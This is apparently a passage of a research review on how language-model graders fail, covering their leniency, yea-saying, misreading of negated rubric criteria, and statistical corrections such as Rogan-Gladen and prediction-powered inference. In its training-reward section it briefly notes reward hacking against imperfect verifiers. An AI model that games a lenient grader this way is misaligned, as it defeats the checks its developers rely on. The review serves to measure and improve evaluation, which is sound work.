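| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Points in science answers | 99.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Computer-use runs | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Computer-use runs | 96.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Banking work, with access to the files | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Productivity tasks, with access to the tools | 95% | 94% |
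| Gemini 3 Flash | Productivity tasks, from extracted text only | 50% | 97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never rejected a point that was present in Zhu's science answers, but it rejected about a fifth of the successful computer-use runs and was the harshest of the models on the English essays. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Sun and colleagues told graders to fail any run in which the agent hadn't obtained or checked its answer through the computer, even if the answer was correct, which could make an otherwise lenient grader reject good work.

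The last two rows show how evidence affects grading. In both, Gemini 3 Flash judged the same productivity tasks. In one setup, it could use the agent's own tools, for example to check whether a message had been sent. In the other, it saw only a record of which files had changed and text extracted from them, and it marked about half of the criteria that the agent had met as unmet. This is more likely because the grader couldn't see the evidence than because it applied a stricter standard. Missing evidence makes a grader harsh if it requires proof, but lenient if it fills the gaps with favorable assumptions.

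Peng and colleagues found that the same grader can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict when checking logs of coding agents, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning and near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite: it overlooked missing steps in the coding logs but was strict about facts and formatting in the reports. The three strongest graders also tended to fail on different criteria. On average, a pair of them shared only 16% of their combined errors on the reports and 21% on the coding logs.

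Newer versions of a model aren't reliably stricter or more lenient either. In the essay study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores that averaged 125 points higher than Nova Lite's.

Strong recent models that can inspect the work typically have much higher true-negative rates than Jain and colleagues' graders. On the banking tasks, the scores Dücker and colleagues report imply that GPT-6.1-Sol caught at least 74% of the unmet criteria and Gemini 3.8 Flash at least 81%. The best graders in Peng's study were about as accurate as the human annotators were before the final review. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) was 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for people. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%.

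Leniency is therefore common among LLM graders, but not universal. They are most consistently lenient when they have to work out for themselves whether work is complete or correct, especially if the grader is weak, the fault is an omission, or the author claims success. When they misgrade essays, they are usually too harsh. Longer and more detailed instructions tend to make graders stricter, though in the studies here this changed few verdicts.

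Human essay raters also apply different standards to different criteria, but a rater's average severity is still useful for adjusting scores on the same test. For a language model, it is safest to assume that an error rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt, evidence and task that was tested.

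## Reversed and negated criteria given to language-model graders

Balanced keying works only if respondents notice which items are reversed, and people often miss this, especially when an item contains a negation. Before using reversed criteria to look for yea-saying in LLM graders, we need to know whether the graders read them correctly. Researchers have tried three kinds of change, and an accurate grader should respond differently to each:

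| Change | Example | What an accurate grader does |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The response states the daily dose" | Gives its verdict |
| Opposite meaning | "The response omits the daily dose" | Reverses the verdict |
| Same meaning, negated wording | "The response does not omit the daily dose" | Keeps the verdict |
| Reversed scale | 1 means "excellent" instead of 5 | Changes the number but keeps the judgment |

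### Criteria with the opposite meaning

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, they had a small language model, Mistral-7B, reverse a criterion. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, then judged the same response against the original criterion and the reversed one. Its verdict should always have changed, but it usually didn't:

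| Verdicts on the two criteria | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, one no | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Yes to both | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| No to both | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Acquiescence would make the grader answer "yes" to both criteria, which it rarely did. Its rates of "yes" to the two criteria add up to only 18% for Gemma's responses and 38% for Llama's, instead of 100%, which looks like strong nay-saying.

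However, the same grader didn't favor "no" in the team's other experiment, in which Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The published counts imply that the grader accepted 59% of the first kind and 40% of the second, which gives a d' of about 0.5 and a c of almost 0. The grader distinguished the two kinds poorly, but it answered "yes" about half the time.

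A more likely explanation for the many double "no" verdicts is that the reversed criteria often weren't exact opposites of the originals. Suppose the original is "recommends a blood test" and the reversal is "advises against a blood test". A response that doesn't mention blood tests meets neither, so "no" to both is correct. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that each reversal had the opposite meaning, but that doesn't guarantee that every response meets one of the two criteria.

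*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) provides a partial test of this explanation because it included the same grader, Qwen2.5-7B, and used better-matched opposites. The study asked 14 models questions such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" in separate prompts. Its 3,300 test cases covered toxicity, grammar, the truthfulness of answers, and whether a response gave concrete help with something prohibited. Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself in 17% of cases on average, compared with 68–83% on HealthBench. The tasks also differ in difficulty, but the grader's small size can't explain the HealthBench result by itself.

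Hwang and colleagues report how often each model contradicted itself and how often it said yes overall. From these figures we can work out roughly how often it gave each kind of contradictory answer:

| Grader | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11% | 48% |

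All four Llama models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", but the leans were small in every model except Qwen2.5 3B. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. GPT-5-mini gave inconsistent verdicts in 0.8% of cases when identical prompts were repeated, and in 5.7% when the question was reversed.

Larger models therefore sometimes acquiesce when judging text, but far too rarely to explain the most lenient graders, such as those in Jain and colleagues' study. Nobody gave those graders reversed questions, so they could have acquiesced more often when judging programming feedback.

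The models' explanations suggest that some contradictions come from how the models search for evidence. GPT-5 judged a response to someone who wanted to design a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It agreed that the response gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements, but also agreed that the response avoided concrete guidance, saying the description was only general. This resembles confirmation bias in questionnaires, where a question brings supporting examples to mind. But in another case GPT-5 argued against both versions of the criterion, saying that a response about stealing from a charity was too vague to help a thief but too specific to be harmless.

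### Criteria with the same meaning

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) varied the wording of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations while keeping the meaning fixed. One criterion was whether the counselor summarizes the discussion at the end. Each criterion had an affirmative version and an equivalent negated one, as well as a version with a condition ("If the client has not asked for advice...") and an equivalent one with an exception. All versions existed in Korean and English.

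Six low-cost models judged 60 real conversations and 144 short constructed ones, with their reasoning off or set to a minimum. They gave different verdicts on the affirmative and negated versions of a criterion in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. The figures for conditions and exceptions were 14.9% and 11.0%. If the two versions mean the same thing, at least one of two differing verdicts must be wrong.

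Claude Opus 5.5 was much more consistent than the six cheaper models. On the short constructed conversations, it changed its verdict between affirmative and negated versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. Between versions worded as conditions and as exceptions, it changed its verdict in 2.2% of cases in English and never in Korean. The cheaper models averaged about 13% in Korean and 7% in English on the same conversations, so Opus's advantage in English is smaller than the overall figures suggest. Opus also reasoned before answering, and Han and Kim don't attribute its consistency to either its size or reasoning.

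In one conversation, the counselor summarized the discussion in the final turn, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the criterion as met under both English wordings and the affirmative Korean one. The negated Korean criterion meant "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Haiku marked this as violated, explaining that the counselor did summarize, so it identified the evidence correctly but inverted the rule. On this criterion, the verdict changed between the two Korean wordings but not between the English ones for 25 combinations of a model and a conversation. In 23 of them, the negated Korean verdict differed from the other three.

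Haiku's explanation looks correct on its own, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the explanation with the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an auditing prompt to have a second model make this comparison. But the second model also has to understand the negated rule, so it could make the same mistake.

All of the negated criteria in this study were double negatives, which people also find hardest. Graders would therefore probably make errors less than 12–14% of the time on simpler reversals like "omits the dose". Some of the pairs may also not be exactly equivalent. A counselor who gives no advice satisfies a rule against giving advice without first asking a question, but a rule requiring a question before the first advice might not apply. The graders could answer "not applicable", and the study counted switching to or from that answer as a change.

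Wording affects verdicts, but a change of meaning affects them much more. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the graders' verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". Moving an exception elsewhere in the policy changed only 6% to 9%.

### Why models misread negations

The carelessness that makes people miss reversals can't explain a grader's errors on a single criterion in a fresh conversation.

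In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When they had answered the original question correctly, eight models repeated that answer ("Madrid") for the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

In the open models, the team found that negation mainly works by weakening the original answer and strengthening an alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the weakening may not be enough. Models did repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Research suggests that people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude, so knowing the answer should help them.

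These rates don't apply to yes/no grading, where the grader doesn't have to come up with an alternative. Still, if graders process negated criteria in a similar way, they may misread them most often when the evidence is clear. But acquiescence should be strongest on borderline work, as it is for people facing ambiguous questions. Sorting contradictory verdicts by how clear the case is might therefore help to distinguish misreading from acquiescence.

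### Reversing the numbers

A grader that gives scores from 1 to 5 may favor particular numbers whatever they mean. To check this, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven graders the usual scale and one on which 1 was the best score. They subtracted the reversed scores from 6, as a psychologist does with a reverse-keyed item, and measured how often the two scores matched. (One of the five benchmarks used a ten-point scale, with the equivalent conversion.)

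Graders don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so the team also ran the normal scale twice. Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when it judged a set of summaries twice, but in only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only 4, a difference we would miss if we compared only the figures for the reversed scale.

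Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. Agreement tended to fall less on criteria that a grader can check against a source. On the summaries, six of the seven graders lost the least agreement on consistency with the original text and the most on coherence or relevance.

The loss of agreement shows that the numbers affect grading, but it doesn't show whether graders favor high ones, so it isn't evidence of acquiescence or leniency. Kim and colleagues also didn't test yes/no verdicts. The closest equivalent test would ask a question to which "yes" means that the work fails.

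Averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score brought graders closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. The gains were mostly small, such as a rise in rank correlation from 0.394 to 0.408 for Gemma on the summaries. Averaging any two noisy scores usually helps a little, so the reversal may not explain all of the improvement.

### Rubrics with penalty criteria

Many rubrics already combine positive criteria with negative ones, which take points away. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of financial and legal tasks, penalizes a response for discussing a particular section of the US tax code when it is irrelevant. *LexRubric* has criteria worth from −10 to +10 points. *ARES* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, requires every rubric to contain both kinds.

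A grader may answer whether the response is good instead of whether it has the fault. It would then say yes to "gives misleading legal information" because the information was fine, and the response would lose points for being correct. The HealthBench grading prompt that Plesner and colleagues used includes an explicit warning that a good response should get "false" on a negative criterion. The *LexRubric* prompt includes worked examples, several paragraphs of explanation, and a final line indicating whether the current criterion is negative.

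Penalty criteria can rarely replace balanced keying, because most have no matching positive criterion, and those that do may not be its exact opposite. In one *LexRubric* task, a repairer, a mortgage holder and another creditor all have claims on a car. The rubric rewards saying that the repairer comes first and penalizes saying that the repairer ranks below the others. A grader that answers "yes" to both criteria for a coherent response has contradicted itself, but "no" to both is correct if the response never discusses the order.

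Penalty criteria can also make a grader look biased when it isn't. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Words like "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the grader marked unmet. The team sees this as a sign that rubric wording may influence verdicts. But HealthBench includes penalty criteria, and a criterion that begins "Fails to mention..." should get "no" whenever the response does mention the point, so the classifier may partly have learned which criteria describe faults.

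### A paired test for LLM graders

These studies suggest how to test a grader for acquiescence:

1. **Write exact opposites.** Choose criteria for which one of two statements must be true, and word the opposite without "not", as in "states the dose" and "omits the dose".
2. **Add a control with the same meaning.** For "states the dose", this could be "does not omit the dose".
3. **Ask about each statement in a separate call.** Keep the response and the rest of the prompt the same, but list "yes" first in half of the calls and "no" first in the other half, as Huang did with the moral dilemmas.
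4. **Repeat some calls unchanged.** This shows how much of the inconsistency is random.
5. **Count the four answer patterns.** Keep "yes" to both separate from "no" to both.

Here are invented results for 1,000 responses:

| | Yes to "omits the dose" | No to "omits the dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to "states the dose" | 160 | 540 |
| No to "states the dose" | 270 | 30 |

The grader contradicted itself on 190 responses, but some of this may be misreading. Suppose that its verdict changed between "states" and "does not omit" in 10% of cases. If it misreads "omits" equally often, misreading should produce a second "yes" for 10% of the 700 responses that it thinks state the dose, and a second "no" for 10% of the other 300:

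> expected yes to both = 0.10 × 700 = 70
>
> expected no to both = 0.10 × 300 = 30

Misreading can explain all 30 cases of "no" to both, but only 70 of the 160 cases of "yes" to both. The other 90, or 9% of all responses, suggest acquiescence or a preference for the word "yes". Acquiescence alone doesn't inflate the estimate of misreading, because a grader that agrees with everything gives the same answer to "states" and "does not omit". But the control is harder to read than the reversed criterion, so the calculation probably overestimates misreading and underestimates acquiescence.

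An excess of "no" answers to both statements would suggest nay-saying, but it could also mean that the statements aren't exact opposites. Reading a few dozen of these cases should show which explanation is right.

The test needs a fairly large sample because good graders rarely contradict themselves. Suppose that half the work meets the criterion, so that misreading and noise are equally likely to produce either kind of contradiction. Among 30 contradictions, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would then occur by chance about 4% of the time. A grader that contradicts itself on 8% of responses would have to judge about 375 of them to produce 30 contradictions.

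A person who answers a questionnaire from start to finish may change later answers to match earlier ones, which hides contradictions, or misread an item after a run of similar ones. Separate calls to a language-model grader avoid both problems, because each call leaves out the other statement and the earlier verdict. They also let us ask exact opposites, or the same question ten times, which might make a person suspicious or bored.

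However, the results apply to graders that judge one criterion per call. Some grading systems put a whole rubric in a single prompt, as Han and Kim did for the real conversations, with 12 criteria per request. Earlier verdicts can then influence later ones, as they can in a questionnaire. To test such a grader, we should put the original and reversed statements in separate copies of the full rubric and leave the other criteria unchanged.

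## Correcting a lenient language-model grader

Most remedies for a lenient grader correct its average score but leave every wrong verdict in place. That is enough for a benchmark, which reports one score per model, but not for someone who trains a model on the individual verdicts or uses them to block bad responses.

### Correcting the pass rate

The simplest remedy comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the frequency of a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies their formula to LLM graders. The criteria that a grader marks as met include truly met ones and unmet ones it wrongly accepted. With TPR and TNR for the true-positive and true-negative rates:

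> observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This correction resembles adjusting an essay mark for the rater's severity. But it compares the grader with gold labels instead of other raters, so it also removes leniency that all graders share.

The typical grader in Jain and colleagues' study had a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. If the true share of valid feedback fell from 92.5% to 60%, the share this grader marked valid would fall only from 94.4% to 87.6%. The formula recovers the true 60% from the observed 87.6%, since (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.60.

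But dividing by 0.21 also multiplies sampling error by about 4.8. With 1,000 verdicts, the observed 87.6% is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way (a 95% interval), and the corrected 60% by almost 10 points. More verdicts would reduce this error, and they are easy to collect. Reducing uncertainty about the grader's error rates is harder because it requires more gold labels. If the error rates come from 200 gold labels on a random sample of the new model's work, the corrected figure is uncertain by about 21 points even with unlimited verdicts. Calculating the pass rate directly from the same 200 labels, without the grader, would give an uncertainty of only 7 points.

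The correction is therefore most useful for graders that are already good. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using the gold labels alone. None of the paper's seven graders was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The same gold labels can also serve for later models, an advantage that this comparison leaves out.

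For a release check, we can adjust the pass mark instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for limits on a model's failure rate. If a developer requires at least 90% of the feedback to be valid, the pass mark for the grader above should be a 93.9% acceptance rate. The grader would accept 92.9% if 85% of the feedback were valid, so the check must detect a difference of one percentage point to tell 85% from 90%.

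A correction formula doesn't help if the grader never reports a defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. An observed defect rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but these notes had no effect because the check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Leniency therefore wasn't the main problem. Such software faults are worth ruling out before correcting the grader statistically.

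### When the error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the new model is better or worse than the models used for calibration, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, for example if the new model makes subtler mistakes. Suppose the TNR drops from 0.25 to 0.15 for a model whose work is correct 60% of the time. The grader then accepts 91.6% of the work, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 79%.

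*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can badly distort comparisons between models. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct one. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
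|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates measured on Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse than no correction. The grader accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the gold label depended only on the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer by weak reasoning.

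Fiedler recommends calculating TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each model being graded. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell good work from bad. On the biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against using the same error rates for both. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance. But correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the two models were almost equal. Similar values of J therefore don't make it safe to share error rates when two models are close.

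### Prediction-powered estimators

Another approach is to have people label a random sample of the new model's work and measure how far the grader's pass rate is from theirs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this difference from the grader's pass rate on all the work:

> PPI estimate = grader's rate on all work − (grader's rate on the sample − gold rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader accepts 87.6% of all the work and 87% of the sample, but only 58% of the sample is acceptable according to the gold labels. The corrected estimate for all the work is 87.6 − (87 − 58) = 58.6%. Exam organizers do much the same when they use benchmark essays to measure how far a rater's marks are from the experts'.

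A refinement, PPI++, starts from the gold rate and uses the grader only as much as it deserves:

> PPI++ estimate = gold rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all work − grader's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ is zero and the estimate is just the gold rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the labelled and unlabelled work come from the same source. Its formulas give the following uncertainties for a true rate of 60%, 200 gold labels and unlimited verdicts. The second grader is Claude Haiku 4.5 with the error rates Zhu measured on science answers.

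| Method | TPR 96%, TNR 25% | TPR 99.9%, TNR 89.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±20.7 | ±3.0 |
| PPI | ±6.9 | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 | ±2.8 |

Even PPI++ barely improves on using the gold labels alone with the weak grader, but any of the three corrections more than halves the uncertainty with the good one.

PPI's drawback is that it needs gold labels for each new model. Suppose a team calibrates the weak grader on an old model whose true rate is 92.5%, and the grader overstates that rate by only 1.9 points. If a new model's true rate is 60% and its observed rate is 87.6%, subtracting 1.9 points gives 85.7%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 60%. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to use another model's labels turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula, so dividing by J is unavoidable.

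PPI++ is the better choice for anyone who can label some of the new model's work. Rogan-Gladen is useful if the only labels come from other models and the error rates are known to be stable. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size, and the interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include the true value.

When there are very few labels, ruling out implausible error rates can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within limits derived from the labelled sample. The limits introduce some bias but reduce noise. This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately.

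### Panels of graders

Exam organizers often use a second or third rater, and Jain and colleagues tried the same with 14 LLM graders. For each of the six models whose feedback had gold labels, they compared each method's estimate of the share of valid feedback with the experts' figure. The worst error by a single grader was 17.6 percentage points. Majority voting reduced this only to 14.8 points, partly because about 10% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the team repaired most of these, majority voting's worst error fell to 4.8 points.

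A minority veto did better, with a worst error of 2.8 points. It rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 graders do. Missing verdicts hardly affected it, since they don't count as rejections. However, Jain and colleagues needed gold labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The veto is much worse at judging individual items than its small error suggests. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while majority voting rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The veto's estimates were accurate because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the veto would accept 93.5%, one point too high. If 60% were valid, it would accept 85%. For all six models in the test, the true share of valid feedback was between 86.5% and 95.4%, so a developer shouldn't rely on the veto to reveal that a new model is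 much worse.

Voting can't fix errors that all the graders share. If 14 graders each missed 75% of the faults independently, all 14 would miss a given fault only about 2% of the time. In fact, 26% of the invalid items got past every grader, so no voting rule could have caught more than 74% without rejecting everything.

The team's other remedy, regression, applied the equation behind Rogan-Gladen to all the graders and models at once. Its input was the share of feedback accepted in each of the 196 grader-model pairs. From these figures, it estimated the share of each of 14 models' feedback that deserved acceptance and each of 14 graders' two error rates. It also penalized estimates that disagreed with the gold labels. Like the many-facet Rasch model, it estimates the quality of the work and the raters' habits together, but the gold labels keep it from counting shared leniency as good work.

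Without gold labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the veto, and with labels for five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement on the veto, but it compares the regression's average over six tests, each with one model held out, with the veto's worst result, 2.8 points. The six models were also so similar that guessing the average of the other five, without any grader, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression did better than that, but models this similar made the test easy. The regression also assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every model, which was false for the biology questions.

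### Anchor essays and version checks

When a grader gives scores instead of yes/no verdicts, we can correct its severity directly. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays, in an analysis added after the pre-registered ones. Each LLM grader scored a set of anchor essays that already had human scores. Sunkavalli then averaged the differences between the grader's scores and the human scores, and subtracted that average from the grader's scores on other essays.

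| Correction | Typical error on new essays (0–1000 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average deviation, 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Average deviation, 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Average deviation, 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment, 100 anchor essays | 154 |

Estimating the adjustment from 30 essays gave almost as much improvement as estimating it from 100. Most of the error remained, because the graders also disagreed with people about which essays were better, and adjusting every score by the same amount can't change how the essays rank.

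The correction matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It was still wrong about 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders should make pass/fail decisions alone.

A constant adjustment also assumes that a grader is equally severe with weak and strong essays, which was not true on some of the English tasks. It can't correct a single yes/no verdict, which has no points to add or subtract, but it can correct the average of many verdicts, as PPI does, or a probability that the grader gives for each verdict.

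Each new version of a model needs its own adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores drop even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version separately with 100 essays removed the difference on average, though any one calibration could be off by up to about 13 points.

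Detecting such a change is easier than correcting it. Both versions score the same essays, and a statistical test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. Exam organizers monitor drift in human raters the same way. The test needs no human scores, but it does need the old version or its saved scores. For four of the five version changes, 20 essays gave the test at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The fifth change was only 19 points and took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

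### Why consistency can't reveal leniency

All of these corrections need gold labels or human scores at some point. It would be convenient to judge a grader from its verdicts alone, as psychologists judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency. The usual measure of this consistency for yes/no items is KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha. It is high if responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others.

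Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science answers, compared with 0.523 for the gold labels on the same answers. By this measure, the grader looked as reliable as a perfect one, even though it wrongly accepted a tenth of the missing points.

The match was partly luck. If Haiku had made the same number of errors at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but Haiku's errors clustered in a way that raised it. The more basic problem is that KR-20 depends heavily on the answers being graded. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 compares verdicts with one another, so it cannot show that too many of them are "yes".

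Repeating the same call doesn't reveal leniency either. In the essay study, most graders gave fairly reproducible scores on the first attempt, and averaging several attempts made the scores more stable but did not remove the graders' bias.

Factor models for acquiescence in questionnaires need hundreds of respondents, but a grading system has one grader or perhaps a dozen. The graders also make many of the same mistakes, so if all of them accept a faulty response, a statistical model that assumes independent errors will classify it as good.

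We could treat the graded responses as the respondents instead, since there are thousands of them. With balanced criteria, a random-intercept model could then show whether the grader marks both a criterion and its opposite as met more often for some responses than for others. The paired test with reversed criteria is simpler, and it can also detect a bias toward marking criteria as met that is the same for every response, which the random-intercept model can't.

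### Correcting single verdicts

Even a perfect correction of the average doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. If 60% of the feedback is valid and the grader has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, about a third of the items it accepts are invalid. We can use Rogan-Gladen to find this proportion, but not to find which items are invalid.

In training, each verdict becomes a reward. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to single verdicts would turn every "yes" into 1.19 and every "no" into −3.57. This would have no effect in the common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation undoes the correction.

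*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with a yes/no reward and shows that, in this model, the direction of learning depends only on J. Good responses become more common if J is above zero, with errors only slowing this down, and bad responses take over if J is below zero. When the team trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, learning reversed at about J = 0, as predicted.

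The typical programming grader has a J of 0.21, so training with it should work, but slowly. Moving its decision threshold to zero, without improving its discrimination, would raise J to about 0.41. Learning speed also depends on how much the rewards vary. By the team's formula, the new threshold would speed up learning by about 60% if 20% of the responses are good and by about 30% if 60% are good, but would slow it slightly if 92.5% are good. A stricter threshold is therefore most useful while the model being trained still makes many mistakes.

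This theory assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad response, so it leaves out reward hacking. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns of error while training an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. The score is roughly the share of tests passed:

| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
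| Before training | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| All results reversed for 10% of response groups | 0.891 |
| All results reversed for 10% of single responses | 0.864 |
| Results predicted by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 |
| Results predicted by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 |

Reversing the grades for a whole group pushes the model in the wrong direction for that group, but the other 90% of groups outweigh it. Reversing the grades for single responses distorts the comparisons within a group and did more damage. The smaller grader did by far the most damage. Each result with an LLM grader comes from a single training run. The two graders also differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

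The easiest way to move a grader's threshold is to change its instructions. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, verdicts changed more often on ambiguous cases than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. A moved threshold should have this effect, because ambiguous cases are closest to it.

Moving the threshold can also increase the total number of errors. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, the longest and strictest prompt produced 475 errors in 12,000 verdicts, against 406 with the shortest. Some graders need to become more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) studied three models that checked reasoning for errors. Showing them an earlier example of finding and repairing errors reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 6.5 points and the detection of real errors by only 0.3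 to 1.6 points. Discrimination did not detectably improve, but the change was still an improvement, because the models had made up the errors in about four in five of the original false alarms in a hand-checked sample.

If the grader can give a probability or a score, using gold labels to choose the threshold is more precise than rewording the prompt. None of this helps when the grader detects no sign of a problem. It then needs better evidence, such as access to the files it is checking, or it has to be replaced with a more capable model.

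Another option is to keep only the grader's confident verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain grader first searches the web and, if still uncertain, passes the case to a person, much as exam organizers call in a third rater when two disagree. The method uses gold labels to set the uncertainty cut-off so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts it keeps stays below a chosen limit.

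That limit on the error rate can be misleading for a lenient grader. If 7.5% of the work is faulty, a grader that confidently accepts everything has an error rate of 7.5%. It would satisfy a limit of 10% without passing any cases to a person or catching any faults. Anyone who uses this method to find rare failures should instead limit the share of faulty work that gets through.

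## Whether the causes of human yea-saying apply to language models

Nobody needs to know why a grader says yes in order to correct its average score. But the reason matters for predicting which tasks it will be lenient on and which changes will help. Psychologists have four main explanations of human acquiescence, and each makes a prediction about LLM graders:

| Explanation | What a person does | Prediction for an LLM grader |
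|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Agrees because checking the statement takes work | More reasoning makes it say yes less often |
| Deference | Agrees to be polite or to please the questioner | Training on human approval makes it say yes more often |
| Accepting before doubting | Believes a statement on reading it and rejects it only in a second step | It says yes too readily when it can't reason first |
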